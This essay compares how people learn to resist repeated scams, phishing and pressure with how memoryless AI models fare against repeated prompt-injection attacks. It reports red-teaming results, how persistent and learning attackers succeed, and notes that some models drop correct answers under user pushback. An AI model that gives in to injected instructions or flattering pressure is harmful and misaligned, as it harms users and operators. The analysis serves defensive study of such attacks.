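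People can have such suspicion before anyone has wronged them. Ray describes a study in which 102 participants bought sunglasses at a kiosk and then rated how trustworthy the clerk was. The clerk flattered some of them before the purchase, some after it, and some not at all. Flattery after the purchase couldn't help make the sale, but Darke told Ray that people assume the worst of flattery even when the clerk has no obvious motive for it.

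Together with the trust game, these results suggest that a deceived person learns at least two things. She learns to discount what one individual says, which is useful as long as he keeps the same identity. She also lowers her opinion of everyone in his line of work, which protects her from the next swindler but makes her trust the honest majority less. This second lesson is a change in response bias, and a person who has just met a swindler is likely to overestimate how many others there are.

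### A habit without a memory

Everyone in these experiments could remember the deception. In 1911, the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described a patient who could not. She had Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that leaves people unable to form lasting memories of new events, and she did not recognize doctors she saw every day. Claparède once hid a pin between his fingers and pricked her as they shook hands. The next time he held out his hand, she pulled hers back, though she had no memory of the pinprick. When he pressed her for a reason, she said that people sometimes hide pins in their hands, but she offered this as a thought that had occurred to her, not as a memory.

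This is an anecdote about one patient, and something in Claparède's manner may have put her off. More careful work supports him, though. Johnson, Kim and Risse (1985), in *Do Alcoholic Korsakoff's Syndrome Patients Acquire Affective Reactions?*, showed patients photographs of two men, with life stories that portrayed one as good and the other as bad. Weeks later the patients could recall almost nothing of the stories, yet most preferred the man portrayed as good.

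Bechara, Tranel and colleagues (1995) repeatedly showed people a color followed by a startling blast from a horn. A patient with damage to the hippocampus, which is needed for remembering events, began to sweat slightly at the color but couldn't say which color came before the noise. A patient with damage to the amygdala, which is involved in fear, could name the color but didn't sweat when it appeared. A person can therefore learn to shrink from something without knowing that it is dangerous, or the reverse.

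Claparède's patient kept a defense that worked against that gesture, but she forgot the reason for it, so she couldn't judge when it applied. She couldn't recall that this doctor had pricked her and another had not, or that he had since shown her an empty hand. She probably would not have been warier of a pin hidden in a cushion, although Claparède did not test that. Similarly, if the widow forgot her loss and kept only a dislike of the telephone, she would hang up on both the scammer and her bank, and might still open the door to a man with a clipboard. She also couldn't warn her neighbor about the scam, because she wouldn't remember it.

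Research on aging suggests that this loss could matter outside the clinic. Boyle and colleagues, at Rush University in Chicago, measure older people's susceptibility to scams with questions such as whether they find it hard to end a call from a stranger and whether they agree that an offer that sounds too good to be true usually is. In *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons without Alzheimer's Disease* (2012), people whose thinking had declined faster were more susceptible. In *Scam Awareness Related to Incident Alzheimer Dementia and Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2019), which followed people who did not have dementia at the start, those with low awareness of scams were more likely to develop it in the following years. Vulnerability may therefore rise before anyone notices that a person's memory is failing.

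These studies do not show that forgetting earlier scams makes people vulnerable, because attention and reasoning decline along with memory, and any of them could be responsible. The studies also rely heavily on what people say about their own habits. To isolate the effect of forgetting, a study would have to compare people who reason equally well but differ in whether they remember an earlier fraud.

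### Repeated claims seem truer

A person who forgets a deception may end up worse off than if it had never happened, because she may still remember the claim but not that it came from a liar. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino found in 1977 that people rate a plausible statement as more likely to be true if they have encountered it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

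Knowing the correct answer offers less protection against repeated falsehoods than one might expect. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Fazio, Brashier and colleagues used statements such as the claim that the skirt Scotsmen wear is called a sari. Repetition led people to rate such statements as more believable even when they knew the correct answer, in this case "kilt", though it usually did not persuade them outright.

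Knowing that the source is a liar doesn't remove the effect either. Begg, Anas and Farinacci (1992), in *Dissociation of Processes in Belief*, had participants hear statements in different voices and told them which voices were lying. When people remembered that a liar had made a statement, they rated it as less true. When they didn't remember, its familiarity made it seem truer, and on average they rated the liars' statements as truer than statements they had never heard. Unlike Claparède's patient, who forgot the episode but kept a protective habit, these participants forgot the source and kept a feeling of familiarity that helped the liar.

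Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, found that seeing an invented headline once made it more believable later, even with a label saying that fact-checkers disputed it. But repetition did not make an absurd statement, such as that the earth is a perfect square, more believable. A scammer who changes his story every week loses much of the benefit of repetition, except for the parts that stay the same, such as the name of the bank or the claim that the widow's savings are in danger.

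### Mock phishing at work

Employers apply the idea behind Sagarin's third experiment on a large scale when they run mock phishing tests. They send employees harmless imitations of fraudulent emails, and anyone who clicks lands on a page explaining that the email was fake and what the warning signs were. If people learn well from being fooled, these employees should click less in future.

In *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun of ETH Zurich tested this on thousands of employees of one company for more than a year. Some of those who fell for a phishing email got a training page and others did not. The training did not make employees more resistant. Those who received it were, if anything, more likely to fall for later emails, possibly because the page reassured them that the company was handling the problem.

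*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, in which employees were randomly assigned to several kinds of training or to none. Trained employees fell for the test emails very slightly less often than untrained ones, and those who had recently taken the compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. The content of the email mattered far more than the training. Hardly anyone fell for some messages, but a large share of the staff fell for others, such as one about a change to the vacation policy.

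The lesson in the hospital trial may have failed because most people left the training page within a minute, many of them at once. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were fooled less often afterward, but they had chosen to complete it and may already have been more careful.

In an earlier trial, *School of Phish* (2009), Kumaraguru, Cranshaw and colleagues found that training after a click did reduce later clicks among students and staff at Carnegie Mellon University, and that the benefit lasted for weeks. The two later trials are larger and closer to how employers now use such training, so they deserve more weight on what it achieves in practice. They are weaker evidence about what people can learn when they pay attention. Sagarin's students had come to read the explanation and then judged advertisements one at a time, whereas an employee with forty unread emails doesn't start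 judging them until something makes her suspicious.

### Victims who pay again

Fraud victims have a much stronger reason to learn than an employee who clicked on a harmless link, yet some pay a second time. In a recovery scam, someone contacts a victim and offers to get her money back for a fee. He may claim to be a lawyer or to work for a government agency. He often seems credible because he knows how much she lost and to whom, having bought her details or defrauded her himself. She remembers the first fraud, and the scammer uses that memory as his opening, as Boots's second agent used the record of an earlier agreement.

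*The Psychology of Scams* (2009), a report by Lea, Fischer and Evans for the British Office of Fair Trading, found that people who had responded to a scam before were more likely to show interest in another. This could be because whatever made them susceptible the first time, such as loneliness or debt, is often still there, or because people get more calls once their names are on scammers' lists. Both explanations are at least as plausible as the idea that victims learn nothing.

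If the second explanation is right, victims can become harder to fool and still be fooled more often. Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman has a 4 percent chance of falling for any one scam call and gets ten calls in a year. If the calls are independent, her chance of falling for at least one is about 34 percent. She loses money, becomes more careful, and halves her risk to 2 percent per call. But her name is now on a list, and she gets fifty calls the next year. Her chance of falling for at least one rises to about 64 percent.

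### The standard that people set

People start out poor at detecting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined many experiments in which people judged whether someone was lying, and found that they did only slightly better than chance. Most people believe most of what they hear, which works well enough because most of it is true.

Experience improves on this under fairly narrow conditions. The target has to discover the lie soon, remember it, and understand how it worked, and the next attempt has to come from the same person or use the same trick. Even then, the participants in the trust game mostly needed a second lie to learn. There is little good evidence that having been fooled before helps people tell an honest request from a dishonest one when a stranger brings a new story on a busy day. There is rather more evidence that it makes them distrust both.

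Much of what protects people from manipulation comes from other people and institutions. A bank holds a large transfer for a day, or a daughter asks who was on the phone. In the ETH Zurich trial, employees could report suspicious emails with a button, and enough of them did so quickly for the company to detect new phishing campaigns while they were still going on. Although many employees kept clicking on phishing emails, these reports could protect colleagues who suspected nothing.

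A model that did no better than a person who had been fooled once would therefore not be very hard to fool again. It might need to do much better, because a model can face far more attempts than a person does.

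## Deliberation under pressure in people

The widow's third defense is to hang up, think, and call her bank. She can do this without remembering any earlier call, so it looks like the easiest of her three defenses to give a target that has no memory. But it requires a few quiet minutes, which a competent scammer tries to deny her. The false tax official sets a noon deadline to leave her no time to ask anyone.

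Pressure can interfere with checking by distracting people. Petty, Wells and Brock (1976), in *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda*, had students listen to a persuasive message while keeping track of flashes on a screen. Distraction made weak arguments more convincing and strong ones less so. It evidently kept the students from judging the arguments, rather than making them agree with everything.

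Strong feelings, pleasant or unpleasant, can make people easier to sell to. In *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*, Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2018) put people into a highly positive, highly negative or calm state and then showed them misleading advertisements. Among participants who felt the intended emotion, both kinds of arousal increased the stated intention to buy. Scammers may therefore do as well with news of a lottery win as with news of a car crash.

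Authority gives people a reason not to check. In Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), 26 of 40 men gave a stranger what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest setting, because an experimenter told them to continue. The experimenter had a series of increasingly firm replies for men who hesitated, so the pressure was repeated as well as authoritative.

### Belief under distraction and time pressure

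In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone argued that people cannot understand a statement without at first believing it. Rejecting it is a separate step that takes effort, so people who are busy or hurried may never reach it. They credit the idea to Spinoza and contrast it with Descartes's view that people can understand a claim before deciding whether to believe it.

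Participants in one experiment acted as trial judges and read two crime reports in which true statements appeared in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other look milder. Half of the participants also had to watch for a particular digit among numbers moving across the screen. According to Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays, undistracted participants recommended 7.03 years in prison when the false statements made the crime look worse and 6.03 when they made it look milder. Distracted participants recommended a sentence nearly twice as long in the first case as in the second. They also misremembered more of the false statements as true.

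These experiments used distraction. Only the third used time pressure. Its participants received false information about a college student and judged how likable the student was, and the result was similar.

Later researchers could not reproduce the effect of distraction. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, adapted the crime reports into French and had one speaker read the true statements and another the false ones. Half of the 74 participants counted forms of the verb *avoir* as they listened. The false statements shifted judgments by 0.57 standard deviations among undistracted listeners and 0.48 among those who were counting. In a second experiment, with colored text and a digit task much like the original, distraction again made no significant difference to judgments.

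That second experiment had only 43 participants, and the distracted ones responded correctly on 18 percent of the digit trials, so some may have largely ignored the task. But distraction worsened their memory in general, which suggests that it kept them busy. Pantazi and colleagues did not test time pressure, so their result leaves the third of the original experiments unchallenged. Their finding is in one respect more worrying than the original claim, because false statements influenced people's judgment even when they were paying full attention and the researchers had told them exactly which speaker to disbelieve.

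Knowledge of the subject seems to help more than attention does. The original experiments used invented facts that nobody could already know. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don’t have to believe everything you read*, used statements about the real world. They taught 36 students a series of statements, each followed by the word "true" or "false", and distracted them during half of the labels. When the students knew little about a false statement, such as "Tooth paste contains sulfur", distraction reduced correct answers in a later test from 55 to 45 percent. When they had firm knowledge, as with "Soft soap is edible", correct answers fell from 83 to 79 percent. The second drop narrowly missed statistical significance, so knowledge may have reduced the effect of distraction without removing it.

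*Plausibility matters* (Vorms, Harris and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier experiment by Gilbert's group and varied how plausible the claims were. Distracted people did not become more likely to believe the implausible claims. If anything, they seemed to register them as false from the start. Some philosophers still defend the Spinozan view. *Belief*, for example, argues that people often believe claims without considering their plausibility or checking their source. But the evidence on knowledge and plausibility makes it unlikely that a hurried person believes just anything. She probably falls back on what sounds reasonable to her. That would protect the widow from a caller who makes an absurd claim about her savings, but not from one who describes a bank procedure she has never had reason to learn.

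Having something at stake can also help, if people know about it early enough. In *The Achilles’ heel of the truth bias?* (Pantazi, Klein and Kissine, 2024), the team repeated the crime reports with 72 Belgian volunteers and promised half of them a bonus of 5 euros for each report if they proposed a fair sentence. The false statements influenced the volunteers without a bonus but had no detectable effect on those with one. In a second experiment, with 284 people online, high stakes helped only if they were in place while people took in the false information. In the team's earlier work, neither making people accountable for their judgments nor using professional judges as participants had reduced the bias.

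### Quick answers and second thoughts

In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) tested more directly whether thinking improves judgment. They showed people headlines that had appeared on social media, half true and half false, and asked whether each described something that had happened. Participants had to give their first answer within seven seconds while holding a pattern of five dots in memory. They then saw the headline again, with no time limit and no dots, and could change their answer. A separate group answered only once, without the time limit or the memory task. The main experiment recruited 1,012 people, and another 623 took part in a pilot with politically neutral headlines.

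After reflecting, people were better at telling true headlines from false ones. They believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. The regression results imply that the odds of calling a false headline accurate fell by roughly a third.

The experiment also tested a rival theory that people deliberate mainly to defend what their political side already believes. If so, deliberating should have made Democrats and Republicans more partisan. Participants did favor headlines that suited their party, but no more after deliberating than before.

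However, people who gave a hurried answer and then reconsidered ended up slightly less accurate than people who answered once at leisure, both for neutral headlines and for those that went against the participant's politics. It may therefore be better to think before answering than to reconsider afterward, even if only seconds later.

*Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports a similar effect from comparing people who judged news headlines under a time limit with people who had no limit. Time pressure reduced accuracy from 72.7 to 69.6 percent, and the measure of how well people distinguished true from false news fell from 1.44 to 1.17. People did not become more inclined to call news true. The loss of three percentage points is small, but the participants had little at stake and nobody was urging them to hurry.

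Bago and colleagues also note that their participants believed few false headlines to begin with, so the sample may not have included the people most at risk. Participants gave their first answers under both a time limit and a memory task, so the experiment can't show which of the two impaired their judgment.

### Yielding and shifting

A person can give in to a misleading question the first time she hears it, or resist at first and give in when someone tells her she is wrong. *A New Scale of Interrogative Suggestibility* (1984) describes a test that the psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson developed to measure these two weaknesses separately. The examiner reads out a short story about a robbery and asks the person to recall it, usually once immediately and again after about 50 minutes. The examiner then asks 20 questions, 15 of which are misleading. For example, the examiner might ask about the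 color of a getaway car when the story had no car. The person's Yield score is the number of misleading questions she goes along with.

However well she has done, the examiner then tells her firmly that she has made a number of errors, that they must go through the questions again, and that she should try to be more accurate. Her Shift score is the number of answers she clearly changes the second time, from 0 to 20.

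People who yield are often unsure what happened and reluctant to say so. In Gudjonsson and Clark's 1986 model, yielding requires uncertainty, some trust in the questioner, and a feeling that one is expected to have an answer. Shifting has more to do with how people cope with criticism. Some language models likewise abandon a correct answer when a user objects. The Shift score also counts changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so a high score does not always mean that someone gave way wrongly. Telling stubbornness from good judgment would require looking at which answers changed.

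Gudjonsson also compared 12 defendants who had withdrawn their confessions with 8 who had denied everything despite strong evidence against them. Those who had confessed were considerably more suggestible. But the groups were tiny, and a withdrawn confession is not necessarily false.

### Long interrogations and false confessions

Police interrogation is probably the best-documented example of pressing the same demand on someone who has already refused. In *The Problem of False Confessions in the Post-DNA World* (2004), Drizin and Leo collected 125 American confessions that later evidence proved false. In the 44 cases where they could establish the length of the interrogation, the average was 16.3 hours, and more than four in five lasted over six hours. When Leo observed 182 ordinary interrogations for *Inside the Interrogation Room* (1996), only about 8 percent took more than two hours.

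This contrast does not prove that long questioning causes false confessions. Most of the 125 cases were murders, which police pursue harder than thefts, and innocent suspects may prolong an interrogation by continuing to deny the crime. Scandalously long interrogations may also be more likely to have their length on record.

Experiments give clearer evidence about causes, though the stakes are lower. In *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, Kassin and Kiechel (1996) had 75 students type letters read aloud by a person working for the experimenters. Some students typed at a leisurely pace and others at a frantic one. All had been warned that pressing the ALT key would crash the computer. The computer then crashed, although nobody had touched the key, and the experimenter accused the student. In half of the sessions, the person reading the letters claimed to have seen the student press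 the key.

| Pace of typing | False witness | Signed a confession | Came to believe it | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | No | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Fast | No | 65% | 12% | 0% |
| Slow | Yes | 89% | 44% | 6% |
| Fast | Yes | 100% | 65% | 35% |

The fast pace left students less sure of what they had typed, and the witness's account then took the place of the missing memory. More time to think after the accusation would not necessarily have helped, because they remembered little of their typing. The only consequence of signing was an unpleasant phone call from a professor, and people can more easily believe they hit a key by accident than that they killed somebody.

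Fatigue can also make people more likely to give in to pressure. For *Sleep Deprivation and False Confessions* (2016), Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues asked 88 people to sign a statement falsely saying that they had pressed a forbidden key in an earlier session. Half had slept in the laboratory and half had stayed up all night. When first asked, 18 percent of the rested people and 50 percent of the sleep-deprived people signed. The experimenters then asked those who had refused a second time, and the totals rose to 39 and 68 percent. Asking again more than doubled the number of rested people who signed. Rules about rest can limit this kind of pressure. Police in England and Wales, for example, must normally allow a detained suspect eight continuous hours of rest in any 24.

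### Procedures that create time

Many laws give customers time to think after a high-pressure sale. In the United States, someone who buys from a door-to-door seller can usually cancel until midnight on the third business day. The European Union allows 14 days for most purchases made at the door, by phone or online. Few buyers seem to use the American period. In *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, Sovern (2014) surveyed businesses that had to offer it, and most said their customers rarely or never cancelled.

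Perhaps most of those customers were happy with what they had bought. But the cancellation period begins only after the buyer has agreed to buy, and the experiments on headlines and crime reports suggest that this is a bad time to start thinking. She has to notice her own mistake and then act on it. The right to cancel is also useless against a thief, who will not refund anything.

A payment delay is better suited to preventing fraud because the money stays at the victim's bank. Since October 2024, banks in the United Kingdom may hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Good measurements of how many victims change their minds during a hold are hard to find. Banks can count the payments they stop, but that count includes legitimate payments, and a scammer can tell the victim to try again through another bank.

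The evidence for involving another person is somewhat better. In 2019, researchers at Virginia Tech evaluated BankSafe, a course from the American organization AARP that teaches bank employees to recognize customers who are being exploited. Over six months, trained employees reported preventing about 16 times as much loss as untrained ones. Because these savings are self-reported and a few large accounts can dominate the total, the exact multiple deserves little weight. In Project Sunbird, officials in Western Australia used transfer records to find people who were sending money to countries where many romance scammers operate, and wrote to warn them. The officials reported that most recipients stopped sending money, though some continued after several letters. The project had no comparison group.

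A second person can also make it easier to refuse an authority. Milgram repeated his experiment with two additional "teachers", actors who refused to go on. Only 4 of 40 participants then obeyed to the end.

Scammers prepare for these procedures. They tell victims that the bank's staff are under investigation, so that a cashier's concerned questions seem to confirm the story. For years, a scammer could also invite a victim on a landline to hang up and call her bank, then stay on the line and play a recorded dial tone. When she dialed the bank's number, she was still connected to the scammers. Phone companies have since shortened the time a line stays open after the victim hangs up, but using a different phone is still safer.

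In *The Day I Put $50,000 in a Shoe Box and Handed It to a Stranger* (2024), the financial columnist Charlotte Cowles described doubting a caller who said he worked for the CIA on cases involving the Federal Trade Commission. He told her to look up the commission's main number and said he would call her from it. That number appeared on her screen a moment later. She asked whether he could be faking it, and he assured her that government numbers could not be faked. If she had called the number herself, she would have reached the real commission. The callers also kept her on the phone for hours and told her not to talk to her husband.

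### When thinking does not protect

Cowles did think, and she raised the right objection, but the caller answered it. In the headline experiment, nobody argued back, and participants could compare each claim with what they already knew about politics and the world. If a person can check a manipulator's claims only against his other claims, thinking longer may make her more confident, because he has made them consistent.

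Lea, Fischer and Evans found signs of this in their report for the Office of Fair Trading. Victims reported more effort analyzing the scammer's offer than non-victims did. Many also knew more than average about the subject of the scam, such as investing. Victims may exaggerate their effort afterward to seem less foolish, and people who throw a letter away at once spend little time analyzing it. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that victims don't think. It also limits what the soap and toothpaste experiments can show about knowledge. Someone who understands shares may read a fraudulent prospectus with great interest and never check whether the company exists.

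People can also reason toward the answer they want. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave participants numerical evidence that either suited or contradicted their politics, and politics influenced how participants read the evidence more when they were better with numbers. This seems to conflict with the headline experiment by Bago and colleagues, which gave the same people more or less opportunity to think and found no such effect. That design provides better evidence about what thinking itself does than Kahan's comparison of people who differ in ability. It provides weaker evidence about how wishes affect reasoning, because few people care about a headline as much as a lonely man cares whether the woman writing to him is real. Lea and colleagues noticed that some scam victims had kept their plans from family and friends, almost as if they suspected they would be warned against them.

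Hanging up may help the widow mainly because she can then call her bank. After ten minutes alone, she could still believe the story of the "safe" account, especially if she is frightened and the story is convincing. The clerk who answers the number on her card can look at the account and tell her that nobody has attacked it.

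## What a model without memory lacks

A widow who hangs up on a scammer posing as the "fraud department" becomes slightly harder to fool. She may recognize his voice if he calls again, or grow suspicious when another stranger asks about her savings. A stateless model is no harder to fool after a thousand failed attempts than it was before the first, because it remembers nothing from earlier sessions. Its developers can train it to resist manipulation, and it can reason before it replies, but it can't learn from one attempt to the next. How much this matters depends on how many attempts the manipulator gets and how much suspicion each failure would have raised in a target that remembered it.

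### Success within k attempts

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the chances of another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one succeeds, so

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

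By the same formula, the fraud victim with a 4 percent risk per call had a 34 percent risk over ten calls. A manipulator with a 1 percent chance per attempt needs 69 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. If better training cuts his chance to 0.1 percent, he needs 693, but he will still succeed eventually unless something stops him.

Real results don't follow the formula exactly. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and newer models have since replaced, with attacks that had already worked on several models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time, at least one of ten succeeded 33.6 percent of the time, and at least one of a hundred succeeded 63 percent of the time. With p at 4.7 percent, the formula predicts 38 percent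 for ten attempts, which is roughly right, and 99 percent for a hundred, which is far too high.

### Why the measured rate levels off

Differences in difficulty between the test cases explain this better than growing caution does, because the model had no record of earlier attacks to learn from. If, for example, each attack had a 7.5 percent chance of succeeding in 63 percent of the cases and no chance in the rest, the average success rates would be 4.7 percent for one attempt, 34 percent for ten and 63 percent for a hundred. Gray Swan measured almost exactly these rates. Real cases probably vary more gradually, and other mixtures would fit the three figures too.

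In this example, the average chance that the next attempt succeeds falls even though nothing about the target changes. It starts at 4.7 percent, then drops to 3.3 percent among the cases still unbroken after ten attempts and about 0.25 percent among those unbroken after fifty. By then the easy cases have broken, and most of the remaining ones can't be broken.

Newer tests provide direct evidence of such differences. In July 2026, Anthropic reported 2,800 attacks on Claude Opus 5 as it operated a computer through its screen, 200 in each of 14 scenarios. With reasoning switched on, about 15 attacks (0.54 percent) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If the scenarios had been equally difficult, the successes would have been spread across about nine of them.

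A later test found a similar pattern, with a much higher attack success rate. Anthropic's September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1 describes attacks on the model while it worked on code. Of these, 9.26 percent succeeded, but in nine of the 40 scenarios all 200 attempts failed. If all 40 scenarios had been equally difficult, the chance of every attempt failing in even one of them would have been less than one in a million.

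An average can therefore mislead someone who plans to use a model for a particular job. No attack succeeded in 13 of the 14 computer scenarios, but in the other, each attempt had about a 7.5 percent chance of success, so an attacker could expect to get through within a dozen or so tries.

### What suspicion would save

Now suppose that the target remembers its failures to be fooled, as the widow does, and that each failed attempt multiplies the chance of the next by some fraction r. The chances are then p, pr, pr² and so on, and

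success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − pr)(1 − pr²) … (1 − pr^(k−1)).

If r is one half, the chances of success on successive attempts are 4.7 percent, 2.35 percent, 1.175 percent and so on. These add up to at most 9.4 percent, however many attempts there are. The chance of at least one success is a little lower than the sum because more than one attempt can succeed. The table compares this case with a milder suspicion, which cuts the chance by a tenth each time, and with no suspicion.

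| What a failed attempt does to the next one's chance | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.7% | 38% | 99% | 100% |
| Cuts it by a tenth | 4.7% | 27% | 38% | 38% |
| Halves it | 4.7% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Even mild suspicion makes a large difference because it limits a manipulator's total success over repeated attempts. Against a target that learns nothing, that total has no limit as long as each attempt has some chance of working. Suspicion does little against the first few attempts, though, so a target's good memory barely hinders a manipulator who gets only one or two.

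Under the right conditions, people's trust can fall faster than by half each time. In the trust game run by Schweitzer and colleagues, two lies reduced the effect of the partner's next promise from 58 percentage points to about 7, whereas halving twice would have left about 15. But the participants learned suspicion from exposed lies, while the halving arithmetic assumes people learn it from failed attempts. A person who turns down a suspicious offer often never finds out whether it was a fraud.

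The calculation also assumes that the target connects the attempts. If the widow thinks the bank official and the grandson's friend are different people, the first call may not make her more careful with the second. And a ceiling of 9 percent would do her little good if she reached it by distrusting her real bank as well.

### Current figures

Developers publish results like these in system cards, which report how they tested a model before release. Anthropic took the attacks in its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. It has since retired that benchmark because Claude models had scored nearly perfectly on it for several releases. The replacement tests only prompt injections and grew out of a public competition in which participants looked for attacks that would make an agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending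 money. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States, describe the competition.

The table gives results from the system cards for Opus 5 (July 2026) and Fable 5.1 (September 2026). The last column shows the result of applying the formula for independent attempts to the single-attempt rate.

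| Model | System card | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts | Formula's prediction for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 4.8% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The predictions for the Claude models are rough, because rounding matters a lot when the rate is a fraction of a percent. Fable 5.1's 0.1 percent comes from five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, or 0.07 percent. The formula predicts 1.05 percent from 0.07 percent, which agrees with the reported result. With so few successes, a few more or fewer would also change the result considerably.

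The September test has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, up from 28 and 1,130 in July, and the added ones were evidently harder to resist. Opus 5 itself did not become weaker between the two tests. Its September results can be compared with those of Fable 5.1 in the same card, but not with the July figures. Attackers' success also varied with the kind of work, which the averages don't show. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1 percent of cases when it operated a computer through its screen, in 0.3 percent when it wrote code, and in none when it used other software tools.

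Anthropic has since released several newer models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports in its summary that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, in October. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, but largely matched Anthropic's leading models against attackers who adapt.

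### What counts as an attempt, and what else is running

In the Gray Swan benchmark, each attempt is an attack from a fixed collection. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models, so they are strong, but nobody adapts them to the tested model's responses. "Within 15 attempts" means that at least one of 15 such attacks succeeds. It doesn't measure the success of a manipulator who uses 14 refusals to write a better fifteenth message.

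For its coding and computer tests, Anthropic uses another Gray Swan tool, an automated attacker that refines its attacks. It gets 200 attempts in each scenario. This comes closer to repeated manipulation, though for coding, Gray Swan trains the attacker on earlier Claude models and runs it unchanged on new ones. Anthropic considers the test harsher than real life in one respect, because real attackers usually can't practice on the exact task they want to disrupt.

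Scores from this attacker can also change between system cards. It broke Opus 5 in 13 of 40 coding scenarios in July and in 27 of 40 in September. The September card corrects an error in earlier tests, but the error affected only runs without reasoning, and these figures come from runs with reasoning. Gray Swan may have improved the attacker in the meantime.

Some published rates give the share of individual attacks that succeed, even when the attacker had many attempts. Anthropic gave an attacker 100 attempts per web page to mislead Opus 4.5 in a browser. It reported that 8.0 percent of the attacks the model encountered succeeded without safeguards, and 1.4 percent with its improved safeguards. A persistent attacker's chance of success depends on how those successes are spread across pages. If every attack works on the same 1.4 percent of pages and none works on the others, the attacker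 succeeds on 1.4 percent of pages regardless of the number of attempts. If all pages are equally vulnerable, 100 independent attempts succeed at least once on about 76 percent of them.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figures for how often injections hidden in outside material succeed. The average rates are 3.77 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32 percent against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94 percent against GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna has the lowest rate here but had the highest in Gray Swan's July results, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 43.9 percent of cases, against 30.4 percent for Terra and 20.0 percent for Sol. The two tests use different attacks, which may fully explain the reversal, but an average per attack is a poor guide to what happens when someone keeps trying.

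Safeguards outside the model also change the results. In July, Anthropic tested its own models without its products' extra protections, but it tested competitors through their public services, which may have had some. In September, it left its general safety filters on. When a filter flagged a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead, as it would for a customer. This happened in 23 percent of all runs and about half of the coding runs. The substitution made no visible difference to the rate of successful attacks, so it probably doesn't explain the scores.

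Protections aimed at prompt injection had a clearer effect. In the July browser test, attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 settings. Without protection, they succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 81 settings and against Opus 5 in 11. The protections were a filter that checked incoming material for hidden instructions and another that checked the model's actions before they took effect. With both running, attackers succeeded in one setting against Opus 4.8 and in none against Opus 5.

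Repeated attempts can still defeat such protection. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that attackers succeeded against the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts in 78.6 percent of screen-based tests without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, even without safeguards.

An AI system that has withstood every attack so far may still fail later. The software developer Willison (2026) would not rely on an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts if an attack could do irreversible damage, because someone more skilled might get through. Even if future attackers were just like the earlier ones, 6,000 failures would not rule out a small weakness. If each attempt had a 0.05 percent chance of success, there would still be a 5 percent chance that all 6,000 would fail, and an even chance that at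 least one of the next 1,400 or so would succeed.

### Only the attacker remembers

All of these calculations assume that the attacker doesn't learn from failed attempts. Real attackers keep notes, which help even if they only show what to avoid. Suppose exactly one of 100 wordings of a request always works. An attacker who picks at random and forgets what he has tried has a 63 percent chance of finding it within 100 attempts, while one who crosses off each failure is certain to find it and needs about 50 attempts on average.

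An attacker gains more from repeated attempts if he can learn why one failed, since a single refusal may rule out dozens of similar wordings. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that automated attackers did better against six older models when the attackers remembered their failures and the models did not.

The attacker also benefits more from success than the model does from failure. When he finds a message that works, he can share it, sell it, or use it again the next day, because the model's weights are still the same. The model gains nothing from correctly refusing him. A caller who has tricked a widow out of money, by contrast, probably can't fool her again with the same story.

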